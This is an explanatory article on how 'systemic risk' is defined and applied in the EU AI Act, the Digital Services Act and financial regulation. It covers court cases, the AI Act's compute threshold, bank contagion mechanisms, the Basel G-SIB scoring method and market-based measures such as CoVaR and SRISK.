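# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act, the Digital Services Act and financial regulation

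## What is systemic risk, and which three bodies of law use the term?

Systemic risk is the risk of harm to a whole system or society, not only to one firm or person. The idea comes from banking and finance, and the 2008 financial crisis made it prominent. European Union law now uses the term in three areas. In financial regulation, it means a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. In the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, it covers a list of harms that the largest platforms can cause. In the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, it means certain risks that come with the most capable AI models. A company that falls under the label takes on duties that its smaller competitors do not have.

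### Risk, and risk to a system

The AI Act defines "risk" separately from "systemic risk". In the current text, as Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces it, Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act doesn't specify how to combine the two. The simplest way is to multiply them. A factory with a one-in-two chance each year of a €100,000 accident and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €50 million accident would then both have an expected loss of €50,000 a year. Few people would treat these as the same problem. The first owner can pay for an accident out of income, while the second may be unable to pay, leaving others to bear the loss.

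Idiosyncratic and systemic risks differ in where the loss falls. With an idiosyncratic risk, the loss stays with one firm or person. If a shop closes, for example, its owner may lose everything, but its customers can go to another shop and the neighbouring shops open as usual.

Suppose the power grid fails. One overloaded line switches off, its load shifts to the neighbouring lines, some of those overload in turn, and soon a whole region is dark. Every shop closes at once, however well its owner ran it. This is a systemic risk, and it works through two mechanisms, known in finance as contagion and common exposure. Contagion is the spread of failure from one institution to others through the links between them, as failure here spreads from line to line. The shops have a common exposure because they all depend on the same supplier, so one shock hits all of them even if they have no dealings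 with each other.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) draw a similar distinction from the financial literature in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. A shock can start inside or outside a system. Its effects are idiosyncratic if they stay largely within one entity and systemic if they reach many, so a shock that ruins one shopkeeper but largely spares everyone else is idiosyncratic.

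### Two senses of "systemic"

The grid is a convenient example because its failure is systemic in two ways. It spreads through connections, and it causes very widespread harm. The term is harder to apply when only one of these is true.

"Systemic" can mean that harm is very large or widespread, or that it affects a system through its connections. If a manufacturer sells kettles with a faulty switch to ten million households and thousands of people burn their hands, the harm is systemic only in the first sense, because no burn causes another. If one fault brings down every line in turn on the separate grid of an island with three hundred inhabitants, the harm is systemic only in the second sense, because the failure cascades but affects few people. Hacker and colleagues treat these as separate dimensions in their framework, one for the scale and scope of the harm and the other for the interconnection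 that lets failures cascade.

Much of the disagreement about systemic risk in EU law comes from people using these different senses of the term, often without saying which. *Unpacking “Systemic Risk” Under the EU’s Digital Service Act* (Sullivan and Pielemeier, 2023) describes a May 2023 workshop where platforms and outside experts went through the DSA's risk categories. The companies included 11 of the 17 very large platforms at the time and both very large search engines. Participants disagreed on whether a systemic risk is one that affects a system, such as harm to an election, or one that a system causes, such as a recommendation algorithm showing people things they would never have looked for. This distinction does not quite match the one between connections and size. Participants gave the platforms with the most users as a case of impact on a system, but a user count measures size and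 does not imply any particular system.

The ambiguity reached the courts when Amazon challenged the European Commission's decision to treat its online store as a very large platform. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), decided by the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, Amazon relied on the first sense of the term. It argued that banks can pose systemic risks because their businesses interlock in a global financial system, whereas marketplaces don't depend on each other and so form no system in which contagion could spread. The court answered that the DSA instead aims to mitigate risks "to society as a whole" that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and that independent marketplaces can pose such risks.

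Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, describes the court's choice as whether "systemic" refers to where a risk comes from or how far its effects extend. The judges chose the second meaning. On Palumbo's reading, interconnection still counts, but only so far as it adds to the scale and impact of the harm. A commentary on EU Law Analysis (2026) also treats the passage as an important limitation. The ruling concerns the DSA, however, and the AI Act has its own definition.

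### The three regimes

EU financial regulation consists of many laws. The one that defines systemic risk is *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in Frankfurt. It protects the financial system, meaning all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures, and through that system the wider economy. Separate laws set the duties of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The ESRB's work is macroprudential, meaning that it oversees the system as a whole, while other authorities supervise the soundness of each firm. These include three EU authorities (for banking, for insurance and occupational pensions, and for securities markets), the national supervisors and, for the largest banks of the euro area, the European Central Bank, whose President also chairs the ESRB. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations, but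 it cannot give a bank orders.

The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries, the companies that carry or host what other people post and sell. It aims for a safe, predictable and trusted online environment in which users keep their fundamental rights, including consumer protection. Its systemic risk duties apply only to very large platforms, a term used here to include search engines. These are services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. The Commission itself supervises compliance with these duties, while national authorities supervise most smaller services.

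The AI Act applies to anyone who places AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It protects health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and under Article 3(47) references to the Office count as references to the Commission. The Act's category of "high-risk" AI systems is separate from systemic risk. It concerns particular uses and products, such as AI in a safety component, and a model can pose a systemic risk in the AI Act's sense even if it is not used in any of them.

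The ESRB Regulation dates from 2010, the Digital Services Act (DSA) from 2022 and the AI Act from 2024. According to European Sources Online, the DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022, and the Commission designated the first very large platforms on 25 April 2023. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026. The twelve years between the ESRB Regulation and the DSA explain some of the confusion over the term. As Palumbo points out, lawyers interpreting the newer laws had only the EU's financial framework to borrow from, and they adopted its emphasis on interconnection.

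### Why the law singles out some companies

A shopkeeper bears most of the losses from going bankrupt and so has a strong reason to avoid it, but a grid operator will never pay for all the harm a blackout causes and may spend too little on preventing one. This is the usual argument for extra rules where risks are systemic. One argument against applying the same rules to everyone is that they are expensive.

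A very large platform must identify and assess the systemic risks of its service, and may have to change the service's design as a result. It must also pay for an independent audit, offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, keep a public archive of its advertisements, give researchers access to some of its data and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. In the Amazon case, the judges accepted that these duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Such interference is lawful only if it serves a recognised public interest and is proportionate to it.

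The risk category justifies the heavier duties, and the DSA sets out this justification in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals impose no duties, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. In the Amazon case, the judges relied on two of the DSA's recitals. Recital 76 ties the heaviest duties to the "societal impact" of very large platforms. It treats reach as significant once a service's users equal 10% of the EU's population, which is the source of the 45 million threshold. Amazon wanted a test based on the character of each service. The Commission had considered such tests when it drafted the law and rejected them because case-by-case decisions would be slower, more expensive and less certain. The judges accepted that reasoning.

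The AI Act has similar tiers of duties, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Banking law similarly requires the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold extra capital.

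All three regimes therefore need a test for who belongs in the category as well as a description of the risks to be managed, and the test can be less precise than the description. Hacker and colleagues see good practical reasons for a threshold, because it spares small companies, gives everyone a clear line and lets the regulator concentrate on the most likely sources of trouble. But they think that whatever falls below the threshold may still pose systemic risk.

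### General-purpose models, training compute and delegated acts

The AI Act's test starts from two technical terms. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the clearest examples. A developer trains such a model on a large amount of data, mostly by self-supervision, in which the model has to predict the next word of a text and the text itself contains the answer. Other companies then build products on top of the model, such as a customer-service assistant or a coding tool. The Act distinguishes the model from the systems that contain it, and places the systemic-risk duties on the model's provider. The definition excludes models that are still in research or development and not yet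 on the market.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand of them working together without any loss would need less than twelve days. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of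 millions of euros, based on an estimate from the research group Epoch AI.

The AI Act uses compute as a proxy for what a model can do. A developer can count operations before anyone outside the company has tried the model, whereas the full range of its abilities may become clear only once it is on the market and in use. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's site, makes that point and describes compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability, according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force.

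Figures like 45 million and 10^25 go out of date, and a full legislative procedure takes years. EU laws therefore often let the Commission change such details by a delegated act, which can amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law within limits that the law sets. Parliament and the Council of national ministers can object. Article 33 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the Commission to adjust the 45 million when the EU's population has grown or shrunk by at least 5% since 2020 or since the last adjustment. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires it to amend the compute threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission can update the platform threshold from population statistics, but updating the AI threshold requires it to judge where the frontier of a fast-moving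 technology lies.

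## How does financial regulation define systemic risk?

Article 2(c) of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) Regulation defines systemic risk in the financial sense, and its wording has changed since 2010. The consolidated text of November 2025 defines it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could do serious damage both to the internal market and to the real economy, whether of the whole EU or of a single member state. The real economy is the part that produces goods and services other than finance. Under the same article, financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure of every type can be systemically important "to some degree", so the term covers more than banks.

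Article 2(c) specifies the system at risk and the harm that counts, but not how one leads to the other. A long payment network outage or a wave of bad mortgages would qualify if the consequences were serious enough. The explanation of how financial trouble spreads comes from economists and central bankers, who were writing about it well before the ESRB existed.

### How trouble spreads

The oldest mechanism is the bank run. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at once and lends most of the money out for years. Its cash is often less than 5% of its deposits, according to *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008), a law article on how to regulate the problem. Suppose a bank has 95 of deposits and 5 of capital, the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first. It holds 5 in cash and 95 in loans. If depositors ask for 20, the bank can pay 5 from its cash and must raise the other 15 by selling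 loans in a hurry. Suppose also that buyers, who know less about the borrowers than the bank does, pay only 75% of what the loans are worth. The bank then has to sell 20 of loans to raise 15, and the loss of 5 wipes out its capital, although every borrower is still paying on time.

A depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to go first, even from a sound bank. Deposit insurance weakens that reason because insured depositors get their money back anyway. Some runs are also useful. *Systemic Risk* (de Bandt and Hartmann, 2000), a survey for the European Central Bank, distinguishes between panics that destroy healthy banks and runs that stop a bank that has hidden its bad loans from losing more. Depositors may not know at the time which kind they are joining.

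Contagion works through what banks owe each other from loans, deposits and payments settled through shared systems. If bank A defaults on a loan from bank B, and B's loss is bigger than its capital, B may default on what it owes to bank C. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, stress that the chain stops at the first bank with enough capital to absorb the loss. They also quote Eddie George of the Bank of England, who compared financial firms to mountaineers roped together.

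Fire sales can hurt a firm that has lent nothing to the one in trouble. When a firm sells assets to raise cash quickly, their price falls, and others who hold the same assets lose money and may have to sell too. Schwarcz's example is Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that came close to default after Russia stopped paying its bonds in August 1998. William McDonough, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress he had feared that the fund's trading partners would rush to close out hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts at once, that prices would move sharply, and that some credit markets might stop working for days. The Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of the fund's debts instead. Kaufman and Scott add that fire-sale prices usually fall too far and later recover, at least in part, but too late to help a bank that has already failed.

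Financial institutions can share an exposure by holding the same assets or depending on the same source of funds. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board told the G20 governments in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) that a group of small institutions that get into trouble together can do as much damage as one large institution. Kaufman and Scott describe a version that spreads through information. When one bank fails, investors pull their money out of all banks with similar holdings until they have worked out which are sound.

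Banks may even choose to be exposed to the same risks. *Where the Risks Lie* (Benoit, Colliard and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 220 papers, describes models in which a government will let one bank fail but has to rescue many that fail at once. Each bank then does better by taking the same risks as its rivals, because it will be rescued if they all fail together.

### Three banks

These mechanisms can do more damage together than any of them does alone. Suppose bank A fails owing 10 to bank B, and creditors of a failed bank recover 40% of what it owes them. B loses 6, more than its capital of 5, so it fails too. B owes 8 to bank C, so C loses 4.8. C has capital of 5 and survives with 0.2 left.

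Contagion alone would stop after A and B fail. But their liquidators sell bonds in a hurry, and the price of those bonds falls by 2%. C holds 50 of the same bonds and loses 1, which leaves it 0.8 short, so it fails too.

Contagion alone would not have made C fail, and the fall in bond prices alone would have cost it only a fifth of its capital. A supervisor who tested C's loans to other banks and its bonds separately would have passed it both times. Benoit and colleagues describe the same loop in general terms, in which one bank's default and the effect of its sales on prices together cause the next bank to fail.

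The example depends heavily on the recovery rate. If A's creditors had recovered 60%, B would have lost 4 and survived, and C would have lost nothing on its loan. The assumption that C recovers only 40% from B is also harsher than it looks. B's loss exceeded its capital by only 1, so if the liquidators could sell B's other assets at full value, B's creditors would lose a total of 1. For C alone to lose 4.8, the failure itself has to destroy a lot of value, through rushed sales, legal costs or business that stops.

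### How common is contagion?

Kaufman and Scott thought that this kind of direct contagion was rare. Their best example is Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, which failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, but the staff of a congressional committee estimated what would have happened without the rescue. If creditors had recovered 40% of what they were owed, as in the example above, 27 banks would have lost more than their capital and another 56 would have lost at least half of it. The actual loss was less than five cents on the dollar, and even at ten cents no other bank would have failed.

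Kaufman and Scott also report a simulation by the economist Craig Furfine, who used data on lending between American banks in early 1998. If creditors lost 40%, the failure of the largest borrower would have brought down between two and six other banks, which together held less than 1% of the industry's assets. With a loss of 5%, about what Continental's creditors faced, it would have brought down none. Kaufman and Scott concluded that there was little if any evidence that one American bank's insolvency had directly made a sound bank insolvent. Trouble did spread, but almost entirely to banks with similar holdings that the same shock had already hit.

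This is good evidence against simple domino effects but weaker evidence against systemic risk as a whole. Furfine's simulation and the congressional study followed only losses on direct claims. Applied to the three banks, the same method would have shown C surviving, because it leaves out the bond sales. Both studies also describe the American banking system before 2000, and Kaufman and Scott published four years before the crisis that began in August 2007.

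It is hard to tell how many past bank failures were caused by contagion. About two thousand American banks failed each year between 1930 and 1933. Schwarcz cites one historian who attributes between a third and a half of the failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and two others who think most of the banks failed because of their own weaknesses. De Bandt and Hartmann found this problem across the literature. Many tests for contagion did not control for the wider economic conditions that could have caused the banks to fail separately, and nearly all of them used American data.

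In a crisis, a central bank's response depends on whether the problem is contagion or a shock that has hit many banks at once. An emergency loan to one bank may stop contagion early. If many banks have suffered the same shock, saving the first one to fail does little for the rest, so the central bank would normally support the whole market instead.

### From payment systems to the real economy

The definition was originally much narrower than Article 2(c). Hacker and colleagues date its arrival in policy to the BIS's *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), known as the Lamfalussy Report after the committee's chairman, Alexandre Lamfalussy. The committee, made up of central bankers from the Group of Ten countries, studied netting. If one bank owes another 100 and is owed 90 in return, netting replaces the two payments with a single payment of 10, which is cheaper and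 usually safer. But if the bank that owes 100 fails and a court refuses to recognise the arrangement, the other bank has 100 at risk instead of the 10 it had planned for.

The committee defined systemic risk as the risk that one institution's failure, or its inability to pay on time for lack of cash, will cause others to fail or run out of cash. The definition includes lack of cash because a bank can be worth more than it owes and still miss a payment that another institution is counting on. The committee knew this problem from Bankhaus Herstatt, a German bank whose failure in 1974 gave its name to the risk of paying out one currency before receiving the other. The definition covers only contagion between institutions and does not mention the wider economy.

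De Bandt and Hartmann widened the definition ten years later. They split a systemic event into a shock and the mechanism that spreads it. In the narrow sense, bad news about one institution or market harms others in sequence. They call this "contagion" only when those hit later fail despite having been fundamentally sound. The broad sense also includes severe shocks that hit many institutions at once. They also distinguish a "horizontal" view, which considers only the financial system, from a "vertical" view, which judges a crisis by its effect on output. The ECB (2009) used the same distinction and would ideally measure severity by effects outside finance, such as those on consumption.

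In 2003 Kaufman and Scott defined systemic risk in general terms as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system" as opposed to breakdowns in its parts. The sign of such a breakdown is that most or all of the parts move together. This definition would apply equally well to a power grid. They also showed that people were using the term for three different things: a big shock to the whole economy, a chain reaction between institutions, and the reassessment by investors described above. How often systemic risk occurs depends on which meaning is used. They remark that it is most frequent, almost by definition, if any big shock counts.

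Schwarcz complained in 2008 that existing definitions of systemic risk were inconsistent and had in common only an event that sets off a chain of bad economic consequences. One of the definitions he quoted was Kaufman's, which describes successive losses along a chain of institutions. Later writers, including Hacker and colleagues, have credited it to Schwarcz himself. In Schwarcz's own definition, a shock triggers a chain of market or institutional failures, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, and capital then becomes more expensive or harder to get. He treated markets as equally important to banks because companies were raising more and more of their money by selling securities directly to investors.

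Schwarcz also distinguished systemic risk from systematic risk, the ordinary market swings that affect nearly everyone and that investors cannot avoid by diversifying. He thought regulators who tried to suppress these swings would interfere with useful corrections. Under de Bandt and Hartmann's broad definition, a deep recession that ruins many banks at once is a systemic event, but Schwarcz would count it only if it also set off a chain of failures or losses.

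The October 2009 report to the G20 called a risk systemic if damage to the financial system, or to part of it, could interrupt financial services and seriously harm the real economy. At the time, most G20 members had no formal definition, and some authorities looked only at the effect on the financial system. Under the report's definition, an impairment of financial services is not systemic unless it has significant spillovers to the real economy. A collapse in share prices may cause a recession by making people feel poorer and spend less, but it is systemic only if it also disrupts a financial service, for instance because banks with weaker balance sheets cut their lending.

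The staff also made the usual argument for extra rules, that a firm does not bear the full cost of its own failure. Schwarcz had compared the problem to herders overgrazing a common pasture.

EU law drew heavily on the report. The original text of the 2010 Regulation cites it by name in the recitals and repeats much of its definition. Parltrack's *Activities of Ramón JÁUREGUI ATONDO related to 2009/0140(COD)* records that an MEP had proposed putting a similar sentence into the articles. The final Article 2(c) was shorter. It kept the reference to the real economy and added the EU's internal market, but left out the condition that an impairment of the financial system must cause the disruption.

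In 2019 *Regulation (EU) 2019/2176* replaced the article with the current wording. The text matches the Commission's 2017 proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)538* (2017) reproduces. The 2010 version referred to consequences for "the internal market and the real economy" without specifying whose economy. Now serious damage to a single member state's economy is enough for the real-economy half of the test. The amendment kept the word "and", however, so on a literal reading a purely national banking crisis must also affect the functioning of the internal market to meet the definition. Hacker and colleagues still quote the 2010 version. The *systemic risk* entry in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is almost identical to that version but refers to the financial system instead of the internal market.

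Taken together, these texts describe systemic risk as involving a system, a way for trouble to spread through it, and damage to the wider economy, but few of them include all three elements. The 1990 committee left out the damage. Article 2(c) of the 2010 Regulation leaves out the spread of trouble, although the recitals mention both contagion and the interconnectedness of financial institutions. Amazon's point about interlocking banks therefore fits the economists' accounts and the recitals better than it fits Article 2(c).

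### A definition, or "you know it when you see it"?

In their survey of 220 papers, Benoit and colleagues define systemic risk as the risk that many market participants suffer severe losses at the same time and that the losses then spread through the system. They think research has moved past the common view that systemic risk is hard to define "but-you-know-it-when-you-see-it". Their definition is minimal, and broad enough to cover all the papers they survey. But it does not mention the real economy, so it would count some events that are not systemic by the standard of the 2009 report.

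A loose definition of systemic risk is convenient for whoever applies it. In a 1999 talk, *The Myth of Systemic Risk*, Kaufman called systemic risk "a scare term" that regulators use to justify what they do. The economist John Taylor argues in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* that anyone who wants fewer government bailouts needs a definition that officials can measure against, because a firm whose failure did not meet it would have no claim to a rescue. Schwarcz similarly warned against applying the label to any large financial loss after the event.

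The 2009 report deliberately avoids very precise criteria, which would let firms arrange their business to fall just outside them, or just inside if they hoped for a bailout. Systemic importance also changes with conditions. In a panic, the failure of a fairly minor firm can make investors doubt many others, so a fixed line between systemic and non-systemic firms would miss some of the danger. The report therefore favours a scale over a yes-or-no test, and applying it requires considerable judgement.

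Both sides have a point, and they are mostly discussing different uses of the definition. The ESRB needs it to decide what to monitor and when to issue a warning. A broad definition suits that job because the ESRB's warnings are not binding. A rule that makes a particular bank hold more capital has to be much more precise, so regulators score banks on measurable indicators rather than apply the wording of Article 2(c).

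## How do financial regulators measure systemic risk and decide who must carry extra duties?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees minimum standards for banks worldwide, sets the indicators for the largest banks. Its method gives each bank a score, which determines whether the bank counts as a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and how much extra capital it must hold. Economists have built other measures from share prices, and regulators use different methods for insurers and for the technology companies that banks rely on.

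### The Basel Committee's score

The score measures the damage that a bank's failure would do to the global economy, not how likely the failure is. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the rulebook chapter that sets out the method, borrows this distinction from lending, where the amount a lender would lose if a borrower stopped paying is separate from the chance that the borrower will stop. A reckless bank and a cautious one with the same figures therefore get the same score.

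Five categories make up the score, each with a weight of 20%. The table shows what supervisors measure in each category and the results for an invented bank.

| Category | What supervisors measure | Example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures: roughly, everything the bank has lent, invested or promised | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | What it is owed by other financial institutions, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued | 250 |
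| Substitutability | Assets it looks after for clients, payments it handles, share and bond issues it underwrites, trading volume | 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded directly with other parties, assets with no observable market price, securities for trading or sale | 350 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts outside its home country | 200 |

To score a bank on each indicator, supervisors divide its amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000, which gives a figure in basis points. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. At the end of 2024, the sample's total exposures were €112.3 trillion, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page. A bank with exposures of €3.37 trillion had 3% of that total and scored 300 for size. If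 a category has several indicators, its score is their average, with smaller weights for underwriting and trading volume.

The example bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores: (300 + 250 + 500 + 350 + 200) ÷ 5 = 320. A bank becomes a G-SIB at 130 points. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* divides scores from there into 100-point buckets, each with its own capital surcharge. A score of 320 falls in the second bucket, which runs from 230 to 329 and carries a surcharge of 1.5% of risk-weighted assets. Risk weights make a safe government bond count for little and an unsecured loan for a lot. If the bank has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold an extra €15 billion in common equity, the shareholders' own money. Ten more points would put it in the third bucket and raise the amount to €20 billion. A bank that falls short must agree a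 plan with its supervisor to rebuild its capital, and it faces limits on dividends until it has done so.

The 500 for substitutability is a cap. If the example bank dominated payments and custody so thoroughly that its true figure was 800, its average without the cap would be 380 and it would move up a bucket. The Committee imposed the cap after finding in 2013 that the category affected the scores of such banks more than it had intended. The cap is awkward because it benefits the banks whose services would be hardest to replace. The Committee has said that it wants a better way to measure the category so that it can remove the cap.

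Because the score is calculated by dividing by a sample total, it shows how a bank compares with its rivals, and it would stay flat if all of them became more dangerous together. The sample's exposures grew from €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, partly because of inflation. A bank that kept a 3% share would have grown from about €2 trillion to €3.4 trillion without gaining any points.

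Supervisors can override the calculated result, for example after a major restructuring, but the Committee expects this only in exceptional cases. They have to document their reasons, which must concern the impact of a failure and not its probability.

### The 2026 list

The Basel Committee approves the scores, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009, publishes the list. The FSB named the first group of G-SIBs in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The newest list, published on 25 November 2026, has the same 29 banks as the year before. Only two changed bucket. BNP Paribas's capital buffer rose from 1.5% to 2%, and that of the Japanese bank MUFG fell from 1.5% to 1% (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, Reuters). The Hungarian news site Portfolio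 gives the full list in *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

| Bucket | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
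| 1 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

The Committee set the scale so that the top bucket would start out empty, to discourage banks from growing into it. If a bank reached that bucket, the Committee would add a sixth with a surcharge of 4.5%.

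The Basel Committee (2025) says its decisions have no legal force, so each country has to write the surcharge into its own law. The EU has done so in its banking legislation, which national authorities apply. For example, the French supervisor told BNP Paribas that its 2% buffer would apply from 1 January 2028, according to Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026). EU law also has a buffer for banks that matter to a national economy, and for BNP Paribas that buffer reaches 2% on the same day. Only the higher of the two counts, so the national buffer alone would require the same amount. The new bucket still affects the bank's minimum leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures whatever their risk. If nothing else changes, that minimum will rise from 3.85% to 4.10%. The bank's actual ratio was 4.44% in September 2026.

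American G-SIBs calculate their surcharge in two ways and must meet the higher result. One follows Basel, and the other multiplies a bank's own amounts by fixed coefficients, so a bank's score rises even if it only grows in line with the economy. Basel's method has the opposite fault, because it divides each bank's amounts by a sample total and so misses growth that all the banks share. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed new coefficients that would be adjusted each year for economic growth and inflation.

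### What share prices can add

The Basel indicators come from reports that banks file once a year. Economists have tried to measure systemic risk more quickly using share prices, which change every day. The two best-known measures of this kind are CoVaR and SRISK.

CoVaR comes from Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, who started from value at risk, a standard tool in banking. A firm's value at risk is the loss that it should exceed only rarely, say in one week out of twenty. Adrian and Brunnermeier calculate this figure for the whole financial system, once for times when a particular bank is in distress and once for times when the bank is in its normal state. The difference is the bank's contribution:

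ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the bank is in distress − system's value at risk when the bank is in its normal state

If the system's one-in-twenty weekly loss is 2% in normal times and 5% when the bank is in distress, ΔCoVaR is 3 percentage points. The measure does not distinguish between losses the bank caused through contagion and losses that arose from common exposures.

SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed, estimates how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

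SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × (1 − L) × E

D is the firm's debt, E is the market value of its shares, k is the capital it should have as a share of its assets (usually 8%), and L is the fraction of its share value it would lose in the crisis. For a bank with debt of 900 and shares worth 100 that would lose half their value, SRISK is 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 0.5 × 100 = 26. After the crisis, the bank would have 50 of equity and 950 of assets. It would need 8% of 950, or 76, in equity, so it would be 26 short.

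A second bank has debt of only 300 and shares worth 100 that would lose 60% of their value. It would be left with 40 of equity and need 27.2, so it would have no shortfall and would be missing from the SRISK ranking. Yet its shares may move so closely with the rest of the financial sector that its ΔCoVaR is higher than the first bank's, which would put it at the top of the CoVaR ranking. Both results are valid, because ΔCoVaR tracks how closely a bank's bad times coincide with everyone else's, while SRISK tracks how thin its capital is.

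Sylvain Benoit, Gilbert Colletaz, Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon compared several measures of systemic risk on American financial firms in 2013 and found that different measures identified different firms as the most systemic. The rankings also largely matched those from sorting the firms by ordinary market risk or by liabilities. A supervisor who already knows a bank's size and volatility may therefore learn little from these measures.

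The Basel Committee considered measures of this type and judged its own indicators "more robust than currently available model-based measurement approaches". There are good reasons to prefer the indicators for setting capital requirements. A bank would struggle to plan for a surcharge that moved with its share price, and some large banks have no listed shares. Prices also tend to be stable while risks build up, as they were for most banks in early 2007. The model-based measures are more useful for checking a list that supervisors have drawn up by other means.

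### Insurers and the MetLife case

The Basel method works for banks because they do broadly similar business and report similar figures. Insurers, fund managers and finance companies are harder to compare, so the United States tried to deal with them one firm at a time.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American response to the financial crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's "material financial distress or activities", as FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) summarises the legal test, could threaten the country's financial stability. It designated three companies in 2013: the insurer AIG, which the government had rescued in 2008, the insurer Prudential and the finance company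 GE Capital. In December 2014 it added a fourth, MetLife, the largest American life insurer.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the designation. She found three main faults. The Council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow, without admitting the change in approach. It also assumed that MetLife's failure would cause large losses to other firms, without properly estimating them. Finally, it refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, so nobody could tell whether designation did more good than harm.

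The Council's reasoning on the likelihood of distress was close to Basel's, which deliberately leaves out the probability of failure. The judge objected that the Council had promised something else, and did not rule that such an approach is irrational in general. But the approach is easier to defend for banks, because Basel ranks dozens of them on the same indicators and imposes a modest, proportionate surcharge. The Council was making a yes-or-no decision about whether to subject a single company to a new supervisor and a new set of rules.

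None of the four designations lasted. The Council released GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. The government also dropped its appeal in the MetLife case in 2018.

Regulators have since disagreed about whether to designate companies at all or to regulate risky activities, whoever carries them out. Suppose many investment funds promise their customers instant withdrawals while holding assets that take weeks to sell. Designating the largest fund would leave the rest as fragile as before, and customers might move to them. A rule on withdrawals would cover every fund. But the Council cannot write most such rules itself. It can recommend them to the regulator in charge, which may decline. Some companies also combine many activities in ways that no single rule captures. AIG's derivatives business, which nearly destroyed it, was part of a group that no regulator supervised effectively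 as a whole.

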